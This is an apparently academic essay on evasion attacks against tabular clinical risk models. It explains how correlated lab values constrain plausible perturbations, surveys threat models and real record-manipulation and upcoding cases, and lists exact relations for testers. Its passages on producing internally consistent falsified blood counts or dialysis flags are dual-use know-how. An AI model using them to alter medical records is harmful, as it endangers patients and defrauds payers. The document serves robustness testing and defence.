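# Correlated clinical measurements as constraints on evasion attacks against healthcare models

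## What clinical models read and what an evasion attack changes

Clinical prediction models estimate how likely a patient is to die, deteriorate or have some disease. Many of them use tabular data, with one row per patient or hospital stay and one column per feature, which is a single input value such as serum sodium or age. An evasion attack makes the model's output wrong by changing some of these values at the time of use, without changing the model. Researchers developed many of the attack methods using images, where a slight change to the pixels leaves the picture looking the same. Clinical measurements depend on one another through arithmetic, chemistry and physiology, so a change to one can be obvious from the others.

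For example, the case report *Effect of cold agglutinins on red blood cell parameters* gives the blood count of a trauma patient on arrival at the emergency department. The patient's haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen) was 98 g/L, and the haematocrit, the fraction of blood volume made up of red cells, was 0.309. The red cells were of ordinary size, averaging 93.1 femtolitres. The mean corpuscular haemoglobin concentration (MCHC), which is haemoglobin divided by haematocrit, was 317 g/L.

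Suppose an attacker lowers the haemoglobin to 70 g/L and leaves the haematocrit at 0.309. If the recorded MCHC is still 317 g/L, the values are inconsistent, because 70 divided by 0.309 is about 227. If the attacker also changes the MCHC to 227, the values agree but describe a very unusual patient, whose red cells are normal in size but hold almost 30% less haemoglobin than before. By comparison, *Hemolytic specimens in complete blood cell count* reports MCHC values from 282 to 358 g/L in 84 hospital samples, after correction for burst red cells.

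A clinician would distrust either version. Takami (2026), in *How to Interpret the Complete Blood Count in Daily Practice*, advises doctors to look at combinations of values and to consider a spurious result when the count does not fit the clinical findings. A low MCHC suggests iron deficiency, but iron deficiency typically makes red cells small, and these are not. Girard, Berda-Haddad and colleagues (2025) describe in *Breaking Free From MCHC Interferences?* how laboratories already use MCHC to check the analyser, though mainly to catch values that are too high. A clinician could notice the mismatch without suspecting an attack, and would naturally repeat the test. A model, however, will return a prediction for any correctly formatted row of numbers unless its builders added a check.

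### What a risk model takes in and returns

Clinical models often predict whether a patient in intensive care will die. Karim, Kim and Jeong (2026), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients*, trained models on 51,598 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public set of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. They summarised the vital signs from each patient's first 24 hours with statistics such as the minimum, maximum, standard deviation and last recorded value. The models use these statistics to estimate the probability that the patient will die in hospital. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the best model assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 80% of the time.

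A model's probability becomes a prediction only when someone picks a threshold, and the need for an attack depends heavily on that choice. At a threshold of 0.50, the model flagged only 9.1% of the patients who died, while it correctly cleared 99.0% of the survivors. Someone who wanted a death to go unpredicted would usually not need an attack. A tester should therefore attack only records that the model originally classified correctly. Otherwise, the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked records whose prediction is wrong after the attack, includes the model's ordinary mistakes.

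Other models use far more inputs. *Trust Issues* (2020) describes mortality models on MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the same data, that used 588 features. These were built from the first 48 hours of each stay using six statistics, including the mean, the skew and the number of measurements. Such statistics add further relations between features. A measurement's minimum cannot exceed its mean, and one falsified reading can shift the minimum, the mean and the standard deviation together. An attack that edits the 588 features one at a time does not account for these relations.

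### The formal definition

Write a patient's record as x, a list of d numbers, and the patient's true outcome as y. The model is a function f that turns a record into a predicted outcome. The perturbation δ is a second list of d numbers, which the attacker adds to the first; where δ has a zero, that feature stays as it was. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 studies, give the usual definition. The attack succeeds if

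f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖ is some measure of the size of the change and ε is the largest size that the tester allows. For a model with only two outcomes, "wrong" can mean only one thing for each patient: false reassurance for those who will die, a false alarm for those who will not.

How the attacker finds δ depends on their access to the system. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls an attacker "white-box" if they have full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, and "black-box" if they can at most submit records and see the predictions. Grey-box attackers fall anywhere in between. For example, they may know the architecture but not the fitted parameters. White-box access is a very strong assumption, which testers make to learn about the worst case.

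An attacker with white-box access to a neural network can use projected gradient descent, a standard method. The attacker calculates how a small change in each feature would affect the model's error, moves every feature slightly in the direction that increases the error, brings the result back within the size limit, and repeats. The basic procedure doesn't make haemoglobin and haematocrit move together, so it can raise one while lowering the other if that increases the error.

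This method needs gradients, which tree-based models do not supply. Such models are popular for tabular data, and Karim and colleagues' best model is one. An attacker can instead attack a substitute model. In *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal*, Mathov, Levy and colleagues (2020) built a neural network to stand in for three tree-based models that predicted death among around 91,000 intensive-care patients. Their attack changed the neural network's prediction for 94.4% of 500 test records, altering an average of about 3.5 features per record. When they passed the altered records to the tree-based models, between 20.4% and 27.0% of the attacks also worked there. The rates rose to between 36.3% and 60.5% when they used the target model's ranking of feature importance to choose which features to change. A success rate therefore means little unless the tester also states what the attacker knew about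 the target model.

### Measuring the size of a change

Three measures of the size of δ are common. ℓ0 is the number of features that changed, ℓ2 is the Euclidean length of δ (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single feature.

These work reasonably well for images. Every pixel has the same range, commonly 0 to 255, and as Dyrmishi and colleagues explain, a small change in intensity typically leaves a picture that looks the same to people. Lab values have different units and very different spreads. A fall in haematocrit from 0.309 to 0.209 would be serious but has a size of 0.1, while a trivial fall in haemoglobin of 1 g/L has a size of 1. Clinical records also have far fewer features than images have pixels, and people read each feature individually. In *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, He, Ouyang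 and colleagues (2024) applied the same attack to a photograph of a koala and to a record from a diabetes dataset. The change was hard to see in the photograph but easy to spot in the record.

Dividing each change by the standard deviation of its feature corrects for differences in units but ignores how the features are related. The table shows three alterations of the trauma patient's blood count, each of which lowers haemoglobin to 70 g/L. The altered values were calculated from the original by simple arithmetic.

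| | Original | Haemoglobin only | Haemoglobin, with the indices recalculated | Haemoglobin, haematocrit and red-cell count together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin (g/L) | 98 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Haematocrit | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.221 |
| Red cells (10¹² per litre) | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Mean red-cell volume (fL) | 93.1 | 93.1 | 93.1 | 93.1 |
| Haemoglobin per red cell (pg) | 29.5 | 29.5 | 21.1 | 29.5 |
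| MCHC (g/L) | 317 | 317 | 227 | 317 |
| Features changed | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The last column is the believable one: a patient with the same kind of red cells and fewer of them. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of its three changes amounts to one standard deviation. Then it scores 3 on the count of features, about 1.73 on Euclidean length and 1 on the largest change. Lowering haemoglobin alone scores 1 on all of them. So none of the usual measures treats the believable change as the smaller one, and two of them treat it as clearly larger. A tester who asks for the smallest successful perturbation is, in effect, asking for values that disagree with each other. (Mahalanobis distance, which takes the correlations into account, is one answer to this.)

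Researchers disagree about how to measure the size of an attacker's changes. Mathov and colleagues favour counting the altered features, because they argue that a real attacker wants to alter as few facts as possible and that differences in scale distort the other measures. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) object in *CaFA* that a count alone lets the attacker change those few features by any amount, so they add a standardised limit on the largest change. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) adjusts the distance according to the quality of the altered records. For lab values, the feature count seems the most problematic of the three, since keeping a blood count consistent nearly always means changing several entries.

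### Limits on which changes count

Because a size limit is not enough, most recent work also restricts which changes are allowed. Ben-Tov and colleagues add the condition that x + δ must satisfy a set of constraints T. Dyrmishi and colleagues sort such constraints into three kinds.

Some features, such as blood group and date of birth, cannot change. In their attack on intensive-care data, Mathov and colleagues treated 81 of the 126 features as immutable. An attack respects this constraint by keeping δ at zero for those features.

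Features also have permitted ranges and types. For example, age should be a whole number between 0 and 120, and a yes/no field must hold a yes or a no. Attack software meets these rules by clipping and rounding values. But the rules apply to each feature separately, so a haemoglobin of 70 g/L passes whatever the patient's other values are.

The remaining limits are relations between features. According to Ben-Tov and colleagues, most earlier attacks concentrated on types and ranges instead. Relations can make the other limits much tighter. Suppose an attacker can edit the trauma patient's haemoglobin but not the haematocrit. If MCHC must stay between 282 and 358 g/L, the range in the 84 corrected samples, then haemoglobin must stay between about 87 and 111 g/L. With such a small sample, I would not defend the exact figures as limits for patients in general, but the range permitted for haemoglobin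 alone would be far wider.

### Impossible and improbable combinations

An exact relation holds in every correctly measured record, up to rounding and measurement error. For example, MCHC equals haemoglobin divided by haematocrit when the analyser calculates it that way. A statistical correlation is a tendency of two values to vary together across patients, and individual patients can break it. An impossible combination is a set of values that breaks an exact relation. An improbable combination breaks no exact relation but almost never occurs in real patients. In the table, lowering haemoglobin alone produces an impossible combination, and recalculating the indices turns it into an improbable one.

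The literature often doesn't distinguish impossible records from rare ones. Mathov and colleagues call an altered record inconsistent if its probability, given the patient's outcome, is at or below a threshold ε (a different quantity from the size limit above). One of their examples is a person whose year of birth comes after their year of death. Such a record is impossible, but their definition puts it in the same class as the record of a very rare patient.

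*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) separates correlations from conditional rules, but its rules mix strict requirements with tendencies that have exceptions. One rule requires pregnant patients to be female and aged 15 to 50, although a few pregnancies fall outside that age range. Another requires diabetic patients to have a glucose level more than one standard deviation above the mean, which a patient on effective treatment may not have. The paper also requires the correlation coefficient between two features to stay near its expected value, but a single patient has no correlation coefficient because it is calculated across many records.

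A hospital can send an impossible record back for correction with little risk, provided that it allows for rounding and missing data. *Trust Issues* filled missing values with the average, which could easily break a relation between measurements without an attack. Rejecting improbable records is much riskier, because some of them belong to very sick people. Girard and colleagues note that MCHC sometimes exceeds 380 g/L in diseases of the red cells, even when the measurement is correct. A model has to work for such patients, so an attack that produces an improbable record may still expose a weakness that matters.

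A figure like Mathov and colleagues' 94.4% is therefore hard to interpret. Their procedure returned each altered value to its feature's permitted range but did not ensure that the values could occur together, so the figure does not show how many of the altered records describe a patient who could exist. They left better ways of evaluating this to future work. Their data preparation had also dropped all but one feature from any group with correlations above 0.95 or below −0.95, so some of the strongest correlations were gone before the attack began.

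Even if an altered record is consistent, the attack may not have exposed a weakness in the model. The last column of the table describes an ordinary patient with worse anaemia, and a model that reports a higher risk for that patient has arguably done its job. The record is false, but the fault lies with whoever could falsify it. Dyrmishi and colleagues make the same point about loans, where an applicant whose record changes from employed to unemployed probably should be refused. For a successful attack to show a real weakness in a clinical model, the altered record should at least describe a possible patient, and the change should not justify so different a prediction. Whether anyone can make that change is a separate question, and the answer varies from one value to the next.

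## Deciding who could alter which values

A correlation between two lab values does not stop anyone from changing only one of them. Someone who can write to the trauma patient's record can lower the haemoglobin and leave the haematocrit unchanged, and the record will contain both numbers.

The correlation between haemoglobin and haematocrit constrains an attacker who can alter the measurements only by changing the patient's physiology. For example, both values will fall if the patient loses blood and receives fluids. Relationships between values also constrain the attacker if software recalculates derived features from the altered values, or if a person or program compares the values before anyone acts on the prediction. Otherwise, the attacker can enter any numbers they like.

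Recalculation is a weak restraint, and its effect depends on timing. An attacker who lowers the haemoglobin before the software calculates the MCHC can't choose the MCHC freely, and the resulting record will be improbable. If the attacker lowers it afterwards, the old MCHC will no longer match the haemoglobin, which makes the record impossible. The model returns a prediction in both cases.

A tester therefore needs a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and which features they can change.

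### Who has access, and what they want

*SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security research on healthcare AI, matches types of attacker to the access they would probably have. Patients generally cannot reach the model, but they supply some of the data, especially in telemedicine. They might want a negative result to avoid stigma, or a positive one to move up a waiting list for surgery. Clinicians can usually enter data and see predictions without knowing how the model works. Insurers may have the most money at stake but have little access, so they would probably need help. A company that hosts the model may know everything about it.

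Knowledge of the model and control over the record may belong to different people. Chang and colleagues, in their own evasion test on medical images, assumed a malicious hosting company that might work with clinicians to make healthy patients look ill. A white-box attack on a hospital's mortality model needs a similar partnership, or an insider with both kinds of access. Research here is limited, as only 2% of the studies in the survey concerned disease risk prediction, compared with 41.1% for diagnosis from images.

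The financial motives for altering values are better understood. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) describes the conflict in American health insurance between providers, who want to maximise payments, and insurers, who want to minimise them. Some providers "upcode", billing for a more expensive service than the one they performed. Others stay closer to the truth. The Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers would probably refuse that combination, and to bill for component diseases such as hypertension instead. A claim revised this way could avoid rejection while containing only true codes.

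Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objects that Finlayson and colleagues mostly treat providers as the attackers and neglect what insurers might do. Later cases support him, although they revealed an unexpected incentive for insurers to make patients look sicker. Under Medicare Advantage, the US government pays private insurers a monthly amount for each older person they cover. That amount rises with a risk score based partly on the person's diagnosis codes, according to Mondaq's *Recent DOJ Settlements Highlight False Claims Act Scrutiny Of Medicare Advantage Providers*. The same insurer may also want a patient's claim to look unnecessary. A tester therefore has to ask which error would benefit someone, false reassurance or a false alarm, and attack in that direction.

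### Where a value can change

Patients can change what they report or change their bodies. Few relations with other values constrain an answer about smoking or pain. To change a blood test result, however, the patient has to do something physical, which may also change other values.

Many European countries, for example, allocate donor livers using the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) score, which predicts the risk of death within three months from bilirubin, creatinine and the INR, a measure of how slowly the blood clots. A higher predicted risk brings the patient closer to a transplant. Hunold, Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Experiences from six years of quality assured Model of End Stage Liver*, point out that some anticoagulant drugs raise the INR, so a patient who concealed taking one could gain priority. The laboratory would measure the INR correctly, but the patient's liver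 would be no worse. Other signs of liver function, such as albumin, need not change, and a laboratory can look for this kind of mismatch. But Hunold and colleagues concede that a small rise in INR would not reveal the drug.

Someone who alters a blood sample affects every test run on it but has little control over the individual results, so the values may well be inconsistent with each other. Substituting another patient's blood avoids this problem because all the values come from one real body. Only a comparison with other information, such as the patient's earlier results, could expose the switch. Hunold and colleagues' laboratory in Leipzig found seven accidental patient mix-ups in six years.

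Deliberate manipulation has happened too. After reports of irregularities in 2012, outside specialists reviewed all 46 German liver transplant centres and found serious violations at four. Staff had, for example, manipulated blood samples or reported dialysis that never took place, and some patients gained priority as a result. False dialysis claims are especially relevant to testers because they let one yes/no field override a lab result. Dialysis affects creatinine, so the MELD rules replace the measured value with 353.6 µmol/L for any patient who has had enough dialysis in the past week. When the Leipzig laboratory later corrected that field in 30 requests, the median score fell from 33.0 to 22.5. In 22 of the 30, the lab values had not fitted the stated dialysis. Hunold and colleagues found no deliberate misreporting in any of the 7,270 requests they examined, including these 30, so honest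 mistakes can look just like an attack.

A faulty or altered instrument would shift the same test for every patient, which would be more useful for disrupting a hospital than for changing one prediction. Anything the instrument calculated from the wrong value would be consistent with that value, while results from other machines would not change. In Leipzig, bilirubin and creatinine came from one analyser and the INR from another. Someone who changed values on their way to the patient's record could target one patient and one test. The instrument would already have calculated the derived features, so they would not match the altered value unless the receiving system calculated them again.

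An attacker who can edit the stored record has the widest choice of values to alter. Chang and colleagues assumed an attacker with partial control of a hospital's data, and tested what the attacker could do to mortality models trained on MIMIC-III. They used a backdoor attack, which also plants altered records in the training data, so their success rates do not carry over to evasion. They left sex and height unaltered because neither should change during a stay in intensive care. This is sensible if somebody would notice the change, but anyone who can edit the record can edit the height. Whether a feature is immutable therefore depends on the attacker, so a tester who reuses another paper's list of immutable features also adopts that paper's threat model.

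People with legitimate access have reportedly altered stored records for money. The Villages Health System, a group of clinics in Florida, disclosed in 2024 that it had submitted invalid diagnosis codes to insurers. According to National Law Review's *The Villages Health System $541.5 Million Settlement*, some of the codes were based on amendments that the treating clinician had not initiated and that were made months or even more than a year after the visit. The insurers paid the group a share of what they received from Medicare, so extra diagnoses increased its income. Mondaq's *The Villages Health System Settles Medicare Advantage Risk-Adjustment Allegations For $541.5 Million* adds that employees proposed the diagnoses for a provider's approval and sometimes added text about monitoring or treatment. A person who can edit both a diagnosis and the evidence for it can make them agree, so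 a defence that checks whether they agree may miss the change. Even so, when the group's own coders reviewed certain high-risk diagnoses from 2023, they found about 54% unsupported.

Others apparently left the record inconsistent. The US Department of Justice alleged that the insurer Aetna submitted, or failed to delete, codes for morbid obesity in people whose recorded body mass index did not fit the diagnosis. The codes still increased the payments Aetna received. TechTarget's *Aetna to pay $117.7M to settle Medicare Advantage false claims case* dates the conduct to between 2018 and 2023 and puts this part of the settlement at $11.5 million. If the allegation is right, the inconsistent coding went on for years even though anyone could have checked it with a height and a weight. The Department of Justice's *AIDS Healthcare Foundation Agrees to Pay $1.44M to Settle False Claims Act* (2026)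 announced another settlement over allegedly false or invalid codes on 6 October. The American cases were settled rather than tried, so they are weaker evidence of intent than the German review.

### How sophisticated the attacks have been

None of these people needed to calculate a perturbation. They knew from the payment and allocation rules which entry to change, and they changed it. This fits a 2019 report by Finlayson and colleagues that informal manipulation was extremely common in health care, but that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge adversarial attack there. Their more elaborate scenarios were hypothetical. In one, a doctor types specially chosen codes or phrases into a record to get an insurer's algorithm to approve an opioid prescription. In another, a drug company adds carefully designed noise to patients' post-treatment data.

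A test that uses only gradient-based attacks on dozens of lab values would miss the best-documented manipulation, which is simpler. Testers should also switch one yes/no field or add one diagnosis and measure how far the prediction moves.

The opioid scenario also raises a problem about intent. The doctor is certain that the patient needs the drug, and she may be right. Slee calls an input crafted to correct a model's mistake a "workaround", and argues that in practice nobody can reliably tell workarounds from attacks. The formal definition of a successful attack separates them by requiring the altered record to produce a wrong prediction, but testers can apply it only because the patients in a historical dataset have known outcomes. When the doctor edits a record, the outcome is still unknown, and the edit looks the same whatever her reasons.

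### Changing the record and changing the patient

Suppose a model predicts a high risk of death for a patient with very high glucose. Doctors treat the patient, the glucose falls, and the predicted risk falls too, perhaps correctly. If someone instead types the lower glucose into the record, the model may receive the same numbers and return the same prediction, but the patient is as ill as before.

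Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, offer a compact way to write the difference, though they developed it for advice to people such as loan applicants and tested it on credit data. Let a be a list of direct pushes to the features. The resulting changes are

δ = Gₓᵀa and Δy = G_yᵀa

where Gₓ contains the effects of each push on all the features, including effects that pass from one feature to another, and G_y contains the effects on the outcome. A treatment that adds red cells and raises haemoglobin by 10 g/L would also raise the trauma patient's haematocrit by about 0.03, and it might improve the chance of survival. Someone who edits the record can choose any δ they like, and Δy is zero. The concealed anticoagulant lies in between, because the body's causal links determine δ while the liver disease stays the same.

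A real change in the body is not always an improvement. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, describe a model that screens hospital visitors for Covid partly by their symptoms. Cough drops may change the prediction without affecting the infection, which they call gaming, whereas vaccination can reduce the risk of infection. They propose recommending only actions that affect causes of the outcome, but this requires causal knowledge that the builders of a mortality model may not have. For example, the builders may not know whether treating high glucose might save the patient or whether the glucose is mostly a sign of how ill the patient is.

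In *Trustworthy Actionable Perturbations*, Friedbaum, Adiga and Tandon (2024) address a separate danger, which is that a change can fool a brittle classifier even when it affects a genuine cause. They train a second model, the verifier, on pairs of records to estimate the probability that both belong to the same class, and compare this estimate with the probability implied by the original classifier. For example, if the classifier puts a person's probability of diabetes at 0.9 before a change and 0.1 after it, the implied probability that both records belong to the same class is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the verifier estimates 0.7, the gap is 0.52. A gap above a chosen threshold means the change probably fooled the classifier. They set the threshold so that it would reject about 10% of pairs that really belong to different classes.

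On a diabetes survey, the method searched for changes in weight, habits, education and income that would bring a person's risk close to a target of at most 25%. With the largest budget, it appeared to succeed for 98% of people, but the rate fell to 62% after verification. On the other three datasets, which concerned income, law exams and credit, the verifier rejected every successful example from a standard adversarial attack. That attack had no successes on the diabetes data within the reported budgets, so the verifier's perfect record there means little.

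A verifier of this kind learns from the same records as the classifier and could easily share its mistakes about causes. If fewer symptoms go with fewer infections in the training data, both models may accept the cough drops. Friedbaum and colleagues acknowledge that causation is a separate concern. Their method also needs the original record, which a tester has but a hospital that receives a falsified record may not have.

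In an evasion test, the correct outcome depends on whether the tester simulates an edit to the record or a change in the patient. Editing the record doesn't change the patient, so the original outcome still applies. Treatment or a change in behaviour might also change the outcome, so counting every changed prediction as an error would inflate the attack success rate.

### A threat model for one mortality model

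A hypothetical model predicts death in hospital from age, sex, body mass index, haemoglobin, haematocrit, MCHC, creatinine, bilirubin, INR, glucose, earlier diagnosis codes and a yes/no field for dialysis. The hospital uses it to decide who gets an intensive-care bed first, and an insurer pays more for patients with a higher predicted risk. The blood-count analyser calculates MCHC once. The record system recalculates body mass index whenever someone edits height or weight, and nothing checks the other combinations of values.

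Each row of the table specifies which entries of δ may be nonzero and which must change together. The tester includes scenarios marked "Assumed" as a precaution, whether or not they have ever happened.

| Where the value changes | Who might gain | Features within reach | Relations that bind the change | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's behaviour | A patient who wants a bed sooner | INR, glucose, weight, reported history | Physiology binds the measured values; little binds the reported ones | Assumed; Hunold and colleagues note the risk from concealed anticoagulants |
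| Blood sample | A clinician acting for a patient | Every blood test on that sample | Substituted blood keeps all relations between its own tests but may not fit the patient's earlier results | Reviewers found manipulated samples at German transplant centres |
| Instrument | Someone who wants to disrupt the hospital | One test, for every patient on that machine | MCHC follows an error in haemoglobin; results from other machines do not | Assumed |
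| Data transfer | An outside criminal or an insider | Any lab value, for a chosen patient | None; MCHC keeps its earlier value unless the attacker changes it too | Assumed |
| Stored record | A clinician seeking a bed for a patient, or a hospital seeking payment | Any entry, including age, sex and dialysis | Body mass index follows height and weight; nothing binds the rest | Reviewers found false dialysis claims in Germany; the Villages settlement concerned late amendments |
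| Billing codes | A provider or insurer that earns more for sicker patients | Earlier diagnosis codes | None unless someone compares the codes with measurements | Alleged in the Aetna and AIDS Healthcare Foundation settlements |

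## Listing the relations that lab values must satisfy

The hypothetical hospital's software recalculates body mass index and checks no other combination of values. A tester needs to list every exact relation that the values in a record should satisfy, whether or not any software enforces it. The valid success rate is the share of attacked records whose prediction becomes wrong while all listed relations still hold. If the list omits a relation, records of patients who could not exist will count as successes.

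Some relations follow from what the features mean. For example, a day's lowest glucose can't be above its highest. Others exist because a machine or program calculated one value from other values, and these can fail when a laboratory measures that value separately. The table lists the relations that a tester of hospital data is most likely to need. Haemoglobin is in g/L, haematocrit is a fraction and the red-cell count is in 10¹² per litre.

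| Value | Relation | Why it holds | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean red-cell volume (MCV, fL) | 1000 × haematocrit ÷ red cells | Calculation | Haematocrit from a centrifuge or a second machine |
| Haemoglobin per red cell (MCH, pg) | haemoglobin ÷ red cells | Calculation | Analysers that estimate it from scattered light |
| MCHC (g/L) | haemoglobin ÷ haematocrit | Calculation | Both of the above |
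| White-cell fractions | all reported classes add up to 100% | Definition | The dataset omits a class or mixes manual and automated counts |
| Albumin | ≤ total protein | Albumin is one of the proteins | Separate tests, though the error would have to be large |
| Direct bilirubin (the part the liver has processed) | ≤ total bilirubin | Part of the total | Separate tests, interference, very low values |
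| Anion gap (mmol/L) | sodium − chloride − bicarbonate | Calculation | Some laboratories also add potassium |
| LDL cholesterol (mg/dL) | total − HDL − triglycerides ÷ 5 | Calculation (Friedewald formula) | Measured LDL, newer formulas, triglycerides above 400 mg/dL |
| pH | 6.1 + log₁₀(bicarbonate ÷ (0.03 × pCO₂)) | Chemical equilibrium | Values from different samples or methods |
| Body mass index | weight in kg ÷ (height in m)² | Calculation | An old height or weight |
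| Daily minimum | ≤ daily maximum | Definition | Software that fills or rescales the two columns separately |

A column's name often doesn't show whether its values were measured or calculated. To check, the tester can apply the formula to the unaltered data and compare the results with the recorded values. If the differences never exceed rounding error, the column was almost certainly calculated. If they vary widely, the laboratory probably measured the values. If they fall into two distinct groups, that suggests the dataset mixes methods, as can easily happen in LDL columns.

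### A blood count and a blood gas

A patient with 5.0 × 10¹² red cells per litre, a haemoglobin of 15 g/dL (150 g/L) and a haematocrit of 45% has an MCV of 90 fL, an MCH of 30 pg and an MCHC of 33.3 g/dL. If an attacker lowers only the haemoglobin to 10 g/dL, the formulas give an MCHC of 22.2 g/dL and an MCH of 20 pg. The record still contains the original 33.3 and 30, so one edit has broken two relations.

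MCHC also equals MCH divided by MCV, after adjusting the units. The attacker left all three of these values unchanged, so a tester needs a check that includes the haemoglobin value itself to catch the edit.

Whether the formulas are exact depends on the analyser. Girard and colleagues explain that machines using electrical impedance always measure the red-cell count and the haemoglobin. Some measure haematocrit and calculate MCV, others do the reverse, and all calculate MCH and MCHC. The three formulas therefore hold on any such machine. Optical analysers can estimate the haemoglobin in each cell from scattered light and calculate MCHC from that, so it may not equal the ordinary haemoglobin divided by the haematocrit. A centrifuged haematocrit can also differ from the analyser's by 1–3%, and by up to 6% in some disorders.

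Lab values can satisfy every formula and still be wrong. According to Girard and colleagues, an analyser may underestimate MCV by about 5% when the patient's sodium is 130 mmol/L and overestimate it by 5% at 150 mmol/L. If the analyser calculates haematocrit from the wrong MCV, and MCHC from the wrong haematocrit, the results will still be consistent with each other.

The blood-gas relation, called the Henderson–Hasselbalch equation, connects acidity (pH) with bicarbonate and the pressure of carbon dioxide in the blood (pCO₂). With bicarbonate at 24 mmol/L and pCO₂ at 40 mmHg,

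pH = 6.1 + log₁₀(24 ÷ (0.03 × 40)) = 6.1 + log₁₀ 20 = 7.40

Halving only the bicarbonate makes the logarithm term log₁₀ 10 = 1, so the pH would have to be 7.10. A record with that change and a pH of 7.40 is impossible. The attacker could repair it by changing the pH to 7.10, or by keeping the pH and halving the pCO₂ to 20 mmHg.

Both repairs satisfy the equation, but neither describes the typical patient. People with low bicarbonate usually breathe harder, which lowers their pCO₂. A common bedside formula (1.5 × bicarbonate + 8) predicts a pCO₂ of about 26 mmHg here, which gives a pH of about 7.29. Because this formula describes a tendency, it does not belong on a list of exact relations.

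Halving the bicarbonate from 24 to 12 also raises the anion gap. If sodium is 140 and chloride is 104, the gap rises from 12 to 24, so a stored gap of 12 becomes wrong.

Blood-gas analysers normally measure pH and pCO₂ and calculate bicarbonate from them, so the equation holds closely within one blood gas. Chemistry analysers usually measure total carbon dioxide in a different tube. This total includes some dissolved gas as well as bicarbonate, but hospitals often label it "bicarbonate". A tester who combines it with a pH from another sample should not expect the equation to hold exactly.

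### When a real patient breaks the rule

Direct bilirubin is part of total bilirubin, so its level in the blood can never exceed the total. Laboratories measure the two with separate chemical reactions, and something in the sample can disturb one reaction and not the other. *Point-of-Care Capillary Compared to Venous Bilirubin Measurement in Neonates* describes an analyser that uses caffeine and a surfactant to speed up the reaction for total bilirubin and runs the direct test in acid.

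In *Contribution of the laboratory to a diagnosis process by sequential reflective testing*, Yilmaz, Sen and Gulbahar (2021) describe a 66-year-old man in an emergency department whose direct bilirubin was measured at 14.2 µmol/L, higher than his total bilirubin of 8.7. The laboratory repeated the tests twice and got direct values of −4.6 and −19.3. Both repeats satisfy the rule that direct bilirubin cannot exceed total bilirubin, so the list needs a second rule that concentrations cannot be negative.

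After the laboratory diluted the sample, the results were 4.6 direct and 10.3 total. An abnormal antibody had probably clumped in the acid and clouded the first test. The mismatch led the laboratory to order further tests, and the man turned out to have undiagnosed Waldenström's macroglobulinaemia, a blood cancer.

His other results satisfied the formulas. His haemoglobin of 70 g/L divided by his haematocrit of 0.261 gives 268 g/L, the MCHC on the report. His protein fractions added up to 100%, and albumin's 31.9% share of the 91 g/L total comes to 29 g/L, which matches the separate albumin test. But his MCHC was below the range of 282 to 358 g/L in the 84 corrected hospital samples mentioned earlier, so a rule based on that range would have rejected his results as impossible.

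Girard and colleagues treat an MCHC above 365 g/L as a reason to look for an error, but they accept values up to 390 in newborns and in people with known red-cell diseases. An upper limit of 365 for everyone would reject real results from some of these patients. A limit of 390 would reject fewer of them, but it would also let an attacker alter the values more without breaking the rule.

### Setting tolerances

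Rounding is the easiest source of error to calculate. In a ratio, the relative rounding errors add up. If the laboratory reports haemoglobin as 15.0 g/dL, the true figure is within 0.05 g/dL, or 0.33%. If it reports haematocrit as a whole 45%, the true figure is within 0.5 percentage points, or 1.1% of the value. The MCHC can therefore be off by about 1.4%, or roughly 0.5 g/dL. The altered record in the example is off by 11.1 g/dL, far more than rounding could reasonably explain.

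The tolerance also sets how far an attacker can move a value without changing anything else. Here, the attacker can move haemoglobin by a little over 0.2 g/dL in either direction. For the blood gas, rounding bicarbonate to whole mmol/L and PCO2 to whole mmHg justifies a tolerance of about 0.02 in pH, which lets the attacker move bicarbonate by roughly 1 mmol/L.

Very low values need an absolute tolerance. *Making every test count*, an audit of laboratory efficiency, notes that the laboratory's direct bilirubin test could not reliably measure concentrations below 2 µmol/L and that many patients have less than that. A direct value of 1.8 with a total of 1.5 therefore means very little. An allowance of 2 µmol/L would accept that record and still catch the direct value of 14.2 with a total of 8.7 in Yilmaz and colleagues' patient.

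Different sampling times create a harder problem. A transfusion between two blood samples can change the haemoglobin completely, so the tester should apply the red-cell formulas only to values from the same tube. Summary features make this difficult because they discard the link between samples. Suppose a patient has two blood counts in a day:

| | Haemoglobin (g/L) | Haematocrit | MCHC (g/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
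| Morning | 100 | 0.32 | 312.5 |
| Evening | 102 | 0.30 | 340 |
| Daily minimum | 100 | 0.30 | 312.5 |

Dividing the minimum haemoglobin by the minimum haematocrit gives 333, not 312.5, though nobody has altered anything. Widening the tolerance to 21 g/L would hide the problem and let many false records through. It is better to derive the relation that the summaries do satisfy:

min haemoglobin ÷ max haematocrit ≤ min MCHC ≤ min haemoglobin ÷ min haematocrit

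The left side holds because no sample can have a smaller numerator or a larger denominator. The right side holds because the sample with the lowest haemoglobin has a haematocrit at least as high as the minimum. This inequality is exact, apart from rounding, provided all the summaries come from the same set of samples.

Unit mistakes usually shift a result by a large factor, and the tester should correct them by converting the values. A pCO₂ of 40 mmHg is 5.33 kPa, and putting 5.33 into the formula above gives a pH of 8.28, which no patient could survive. The LDL formula also depends on units, dividing triglycerides by 5 in mg/dL but by about 2.2 in mmol/L. Many neural networks read values after software has subtracted each column's mean and divided by its standard deviation. On that scale a day's minimum can exceed its maximum, so the tester should convert the values back before checking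 them.

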